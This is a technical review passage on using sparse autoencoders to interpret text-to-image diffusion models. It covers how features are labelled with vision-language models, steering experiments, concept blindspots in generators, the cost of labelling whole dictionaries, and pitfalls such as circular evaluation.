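### What a feature is when everything varies

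While a diffusion model draws a picture, each layer holds one vector per image position, and all of these vectors change at every denoising step. To train an SAE, researchers run the model on many prompts and save the vectors from one layer. The SAE learns to rebuild each vector h as

h ≈ s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ

where f₁ to fₙ are directions that stay fixed after training, and s₁ to sₙ are activations, nearly all of them zero for any given vector. The same SAE serves every position in the layer. A feature is therefore one direction in one layer, with a separate activation at every position and step. On a 16 × 16 grid, a picture made in four steps gives each feature 1,024 activations. Feature 12 in one layer has no connection with feature 12 in another.

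Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, which generates an image in one to four steps. They switched off each of the 11 transformer blocks that receive the prompt, kept the four whose removal changed the image most, and trained an SAE with 5,120 features on each. Each SAE's training data was 384 million vectors collected from 1.5 million prompts, where each vector was the block's output minus its input. Since a block contains many attention and MLP layers, features found this way can't be traced to a particular attention head.

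The features in the four blocks seem to have different effects. Those in down.2.1 affect the composition of the whole picture, those in up.0.0 add local details, and those in up.0.1 change colours and textures. Those in mid.0 have subtle effects that the researchers found hard to describe.

### GPT-4o's labels for SDXL Turbo

Surkov and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the features of down.2.1. For each feature, they gave GPT-4o five images in which the feature was inactive, then nine with average activations rising from about 10% to 90% of the maximum, then the five with the highest average activations. (Another passage in the paper gives the number of intermediate images as four, not nine.) They also included copies of the active images with the inactive regions covered. They asked for up to 400 words of reasoning, followed by a label of at most 15 words.

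The labels vary in quality, even though this set includes weaker responses as well as the top images. "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses" is easy to test, but "Concept of containment or organized enclosure" could fit almost any box, fence or room.

The table gives the main scores for down.2.1. Except in the last row, they are CLIP similarities.

| What the score compares | Score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
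| A feature's strongly activating images with each other | 0.76 | Neurons 0.65; random images 0.57; images from one prompt 0.89 |
| The label with those images | 0.21 | Random images 0.12; images generated from the label 0.25 |
| The label with images that the feature produces on an empty prompt | 0.19 | None of its own |
| Share of images from matching prompts in which the feature is active | 0.60 | Random baseline 0.06 |

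The result in the second row is about 70% of the way from the result for random images to the result for images generated from the label. The result in the third row is more impressive, because GPT-4o never saw the images used there. To make them, the researchers gave the diffusion model an empty prompt, turned on the feature under study and turned off every other feature in the block.

The last row shows how often the labels fail. For each feature, the researchers took the 100 prompts closest in meaning to its label, and the feature was not active anywhere in 40% of the resulting images. Some labels must be too broad or wrong, although SDXL Turbo also sometimes ignores part of a prompt.

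GPT-4o's labels for the other three blocks were unsatisfactory, so the researchers didn't score them. The features were still more consistent than neurons. In up.0.1, for example, their images had an average similarity of 0.73, compared with 0.66 for neurons. A feature can evidently have consistent images and still be hard for a vision-language model to name.

### A larger dictionary for FLUX

In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) studied FLUX.1 Schnell, a diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters. Their main SAE had 64,000 features and covered a layer about halfway through the model. At first, more than 99% of these features never became active, because most of the variation in FLUX's activations lies along a few dozen directions and the SAE used its capacity to represent those. Rescaling the activations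 so that every direction varied equally reduced the share of inactive features to less than 30%.

Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the features using images with the active regions painted blue. It described the highlighted part of each image, then the pattern those parts shared. Gemini also judged the description, rating it from 0 to 1 against one highlighted image at a time. For judging, it was instructed to be very critical and to give vague descriptions low ratings.

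The baselines were the model's own MLP neurons and ITDA, a quicker method that builds its dictionary from actual activations instead of learned directions. SAE features and ITDA entries scored about equally well. Neurons generally scored lower, although a few had extremely high scores. The paper shows the scores only as a histogram, so the gap is hard to quantify.

When the researchers looked at the images themselves, they found that ITDA entries mostly represented general properties such as colours and textures, while SAE features represented more concrete things such as hats and faces. The scores had not shown this difference. The test also appears to have used only images that strongly activated the feature, so only the instruction to mark down vague answers would lower the score of an overly broad description. Gemini may also have accepted its own mistakes.

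### Turning a feature up and down

Removing part of CLIP changes its similarity scores, so a researcher needs a task with known answers to see the effect. In a diffusion model, the effect is visible in the generated image. If the prompt and starting noise stay the same, any difference between the images generated before and after an intervention is due to that intervention, and a vision-language model can describe the difference without knowing the researcher's hypothesis about the feature.

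Surkov and colleagues change a feature's strength with

h′ = h + β · s · f

where h is the block's update at one position, s is the feature's activation there, f is its direction, and β sets the change. A β of −1 would cancel the feature. In their main examples they used −6 and 6. The lower setting leaves the feature at −5 times its original strength, so it reverses the feature instead of removing it.

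Feature 3119 in down.2.1 shows how the loop works. The prompt was "A cinematic shot of a professor sloth wearing a tuxedo at a BBQ party".

1. *Look at where the feature is active.* In this picture it responds to chains of lights in the background, so a first hypothesis is "light chains".
2. *Look at other images.* The images from the dataset that activate it most contain party decorations of several kinds, which suggests the broader label "party decorations".
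3. *Turn the feature down and redraw the picture.* Some of the light chains disappear. Both hypotheses predict this, so the result confirms that the feature affects the picture but doesn't settle the label.
4. *Choose a picture for which the hypotheses disagree.* A party with balloons and paper streamers but no lights would do. If turning the feature down removes the streamers, "light chains" is too narrow.
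5. *Ask a vision-language model what changed,* then revise the label and repeat.

Surkov and colleagues carried out the first three steps, judging the pictures by eye. The last two steps would naturally come next. Turning down feature 2345 also removes some of the light chains, so either feature may keep some lights in place when the other is removed.

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) automated the task of identifying what each feature changes in a picture. They generated four pictures with and without each feature and had the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL list the keywords that best separated the two sets. They gave less weight to keywords that came up for many features, so the final label was fairly specific to the feature. The labels included "neon", "desert" and "elderly". Their SAE was in the text encoder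 of Stable Diffusion v1.4, so the features are part of how the model encodes the prompt, not of the network that removes the noise.

They used CLIP to check 100 pairs of prompt and label. The steered pictures had a similarity of 0.216 to the original prompt and 0.228 to the same prompt with the label added. The rise is statistically clear, but the paper gives no figure for the unsteered pictures with the label added, so part of the rise could come from the longer text. The unsteered pictures had a similarity of 0.264 to the original prompt, so steering also made the pictures match that prompt less closely.

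The loop needs controls to be fair. Some pairs should use a randomly chosen feature at the same strength, because any strong intervention may alter an image. Other pairs should be identical, to measure how often the vision-language model reports a change that didn't happen. Classifier-free guidance can also make a working feature appear to do nothing. When Surkov and colleagues added a feature for tiger texture to both the runs with and without the prompt, the effects cancelled out and no stripes appeared. Adding it to one run and subtracting it from the other worked best.

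The location of the change also matters. Strengthening or weakening features in up.0.1 mostly altered the regions where they were already active, while doing the same in down.2.1 altered the rest of the image nearly as much as the active regions. A vision-language model could list a dozen changes for a composition feature, most of which may be side effects.

Shabalin and colleagues found that FLUX features affected only suitable images. For example, a feature for anime style changed the image for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". A single failed test therefore doesn't refute a label, and the test prompts should include some that describe images similar to those that activate the feature most strongly.

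### Finding a feature from a description

*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also lets users search for features with a text query. For each feature, it takes the 64 image patches that activate the feature most, each from a different image, and averages their vectors in SigLIP 2's joint image-text space. It then retrieves the feature whose average is closest to the query's vector. A query such as "red dress" tends to find features for dresses, so the contrastive version subtracts the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress" and searches with the difference.

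They tested this on 1,000 cases, with 100 target properties in ten settings each. They kept the prompt and starting noise fixed and applied the feature only inside the object's outline. The table gives the average gain in similarity between that region and the query, multiplied by 1,000. The reference in the last column uses the full difference in activations between the original picture and one generated from the target prompt.

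| Generator | Direct query | Contrastive query | Full difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 21.8 | 30.6 | 38.8 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 17.9 | 19.9 | 29.0 |
| SANA | 19.8 | 28.4 | 34.8 |

A single feature thus achieves roughly 70% to 80% of the effect of the full difference. The absolute gains are probably overstated, because the researchers chose the best strength for each case using the same score they report, and used SigLIP 2 both to select the features and to score the results. The results table has no random feature for comparison. The advantage of contrastive queries is more reliable, since both kinds of query benefited from the same selection and scoring.

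For one "red dress" feature, doubling the strength nearly doubled the change to the rest of the picture without bringing the dress any closer to the query. The loop should therefore include several strengths, starting with weak ones.

### TIDE and the denoising steps

Because the model's input becomes less noisy from step to step, the typical size and average of its activations change too. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, correct for this inside the SAE. They adjust each activation x with

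x′ = x · (1 + scale) + shift

where the scale and shift depend on the step. The starting values come from the diffusion model itself, which makes a similar adjustment in its own layers. One dictionary can then serve all the steps.

They trained a separate SAE for each of the 28 layers of PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer, with up to 73,728 features per layer. On held-out data, the adjustment reduced the average squared error from 0.0126 to 0.0102, but the cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt activations hardly changed (0.962 to 0.964). Most of the improvement in cosine similarity came from training on a random sixteenth of the image positions.

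Huang and colleagues also found that the active features change abruptly at the step when outlines appear, which fits the common view that diffusion models determine the layout before the details. They started with an element such as an eagle's beak, gathered 1,000 images of it and looked for the matching features, rather than labelling features automatically.

Surkov and colleagues' results suggest that the denoising steps may be less of a problem than they seem. Their SAEs were trained only on one-step generation, but also reconstructed activations well in four-step SDXL Turbo and in the original SDXL with 20 steps. After a short initial period, largely the same features stayed active from one step to the next. However, a feature can stay active without having the same effect at every step. In SDXL, texture features from up.0.1 took effect at later steps than composition features from down.2.1.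 One label may therefore be enough for all steps, provided that the test covers those at which the feature has an effect.

### Concepts that a generator leaves out

Researchers can also use SAEs to form hypotheses about a whole model. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) looked for things that image generators draw too rarely or too often. They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B and had four generators draw a new picture from each caption. They then analysed the real and generated pictures with an SAE that had 32,000 features. The SAE was trained on DINOv2, a separate vision model, so its features describe the pictures, not the generators' internal activations.

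For each feature k, they calculated

δ(k) = σ(average activation on generated images − average activation on real images)

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A value of 0.5 means that the averages are equal. The researchers call a concept suppressed below 0.1 and exaggerated above 0.9, which corresponds to a difference of about 2.2 in average activation. These limits depend on the scale of the activations, so δ isn't a ratio of how often the concept appears.

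Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents. Exaggerated ones included palm trees, wooden backgrounds and dark shadows under animals. Some gaps were specific to one model. For example, Kandinsky failed to draw a pan that the other three models drew correctly. The δ values of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a correlation of 0.82 with those of Stable Diffusion 2.1, but only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. Concepts that were rare in the real images tended to have larger discrepancies.

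Each entry on such a list is a hypothesis, because a concept can be missing for other reasons. For example, a photo captioned "our garden in spring" may contain a bird feeder, but a generator given only that caption has no reason to include one. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that vague captions explain some of the discrepancies. A direct test would be to request a bird feeder in many different prompts and count how often one appears. A vision-language model could do the counting. It could also write the initial hypotheses by comparing the real and generated images for each feature, much as VisDiff compares two image sets.

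### What it costs to label everything

Oikarinen and colleagues spent $1.16 to run an agent on a ViT neuron. The table applies that price to SAEs of different sizes. For illustration, the last column assumes that a single captioning call costs one cent. The actual price depends on the model and the number of images.

| Features | Number | Agent | One captioning call |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE of the size that Ferrando and colleagues used | 8,192 | $9,500 | $82 |
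| Four blocks of SDXL Turbo | 20,480 | $23,800 | $205 |
| One layer of FLUX.1 Schnell | 64,000 | $74,200 | $640 |
| All 28 layers of PixArt-α, as in TIDE | 2,064,384 | $2.4 million | $20,600 |

Using an agent to examine an SAE with 8,192 features in each of 28 layers would cost about $266,000. Repeating this at each of 20 steps would raise the cost to $5.3 million. The actual cost could be higher because every experiment on a diffusion model requires generating new images.

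Captioning takes much less compute because it needs only one call per feature, although in Surkov and colleagues' version that call contains up to 33 images, including the masked copies. Ferrando and colleagues' steering method takes even less because it needs no ranked images, but it relies on a language model that can read the encoder's activations, which an ordinary diffusion model doesn't have. The closest substitute is to turn the feature on with an empty prompt and caption the resulting image. This works well for down.2.1, but in up.0.0 it produced abstract images that were hard to relate to the feature.

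When features are labelled by comparing pictures before and after steering, generating the pictures takes more computation than captioning them. With four prompts per feature, 8,192 features require 32,768 steered pictures, though the same four unsteered pictures can be reused for every feature. A one-step generator runs the network once per picture, while a model with 50 steps and guidance runs it 100 times per picture, or about 3.3 million times in total.

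### Which features to examine first

The easiest way to reduce the work is to skip features that never become active. In Ferrando and colleagues' SAE, these made up 502 of the 8,192 features. The share can be far larger, even when the SAE reconstructs activations well. One of the 150 SAEs that Xu and colleagues compared explained 99.97% of the variance in the activations while using only 1.5% of its features. They also left out any feature that was active in fewer than 64 different images, since a label based on so few examples would be unreliable. Rare features are worth listing separately, however, because they might include one for a memorised picture or for unsafe content.

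Olson and colleagues kept only the features that responded to nouns, adjectives and adverbs in captions, about 10% of the total. A similar filter applied to 8,192 features would reduce the agent's cost to about $950. Their filter works only for features in a text encoder, but a visual equivalent could involve turning up each feature on a few fixed prompts, measuring how much the pictures change, and leaving the features with no visible effect until last.

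The remaining features can all get a quick caption. An agent is most useful when the caption from the top images disagrees with the caption from the steered pictures, or when the feature matters for a particular question. For example, a text query like Xu and colleagues' could produce a shortlist of a few dozen features for a question about weapons.

A random sample is still necessary, because a shortlist of promising features makes the whole dictionary look better than it is. Examining 400 randomly chosen features would cost $464 and give the share of good labels to within about five percentage points. Researchers could also sample by topic to see what kinds of feature the dictionary contains. Ferrando and colleagues sorted their descriptions into 30 groups by meaning and had Gemma 3 name each group from 20 examples.

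### Obstacles to accurate labels

The explainer model may label a feature with the animal in a picture when the feature responds to the background, and Shabalin and colleagues suspect that their pipeline may describe features by simple properties such as colour. Comparing pictures before and after steering helps, because an animal that looks the same in both can't be the right label. It helps less with composition features, since steering them can change the animal too.

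Averaging activations over steps can hide features that matter only at some of them. A feature with an activation of 10 at two of 20 steps and 0 at the rest averages only 1, and may rank too low for anyone to look at it. Recording each feature's highest activation and the step where it occurred would avoid this. An SAE trained at a single step may not learn features that appear only later. Shabalin and colleagues, for instance, trained theirs only on activations from the first step, when the input is pure noise. Steering at every step produced visible artefacts in their FLUX examples, so they steered only the first five of seven steps.

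Using generated images both to label a feature and to check the label is circular. Surkov and colleagues ranked pictures that SDXL Turbo had drawn, so a feature's top images could contain only what the model can draw. Suppose a feature responds to the word "DVD" in a prompt but the model draws a plain silver plate. The explainer would label the feature "plates", and turning the feature up would produce more plates and appear to confirm the label. Real photographs can avoid this problem. Huang and colleagues added noise to photographs and ran them through the diffusion model, which gives activations for pictures the model didn't draw.

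A second generator could also draw the test images, but its relationship to the first matters. Stable Diffusion 2.1 would be a poor choice for checking Stable Diffusion 1.5 because the two leave out many of the same things. PixArt would be better, though all four generators that Bohacek and colleagues studied failed to leave the white parts of a document blank.
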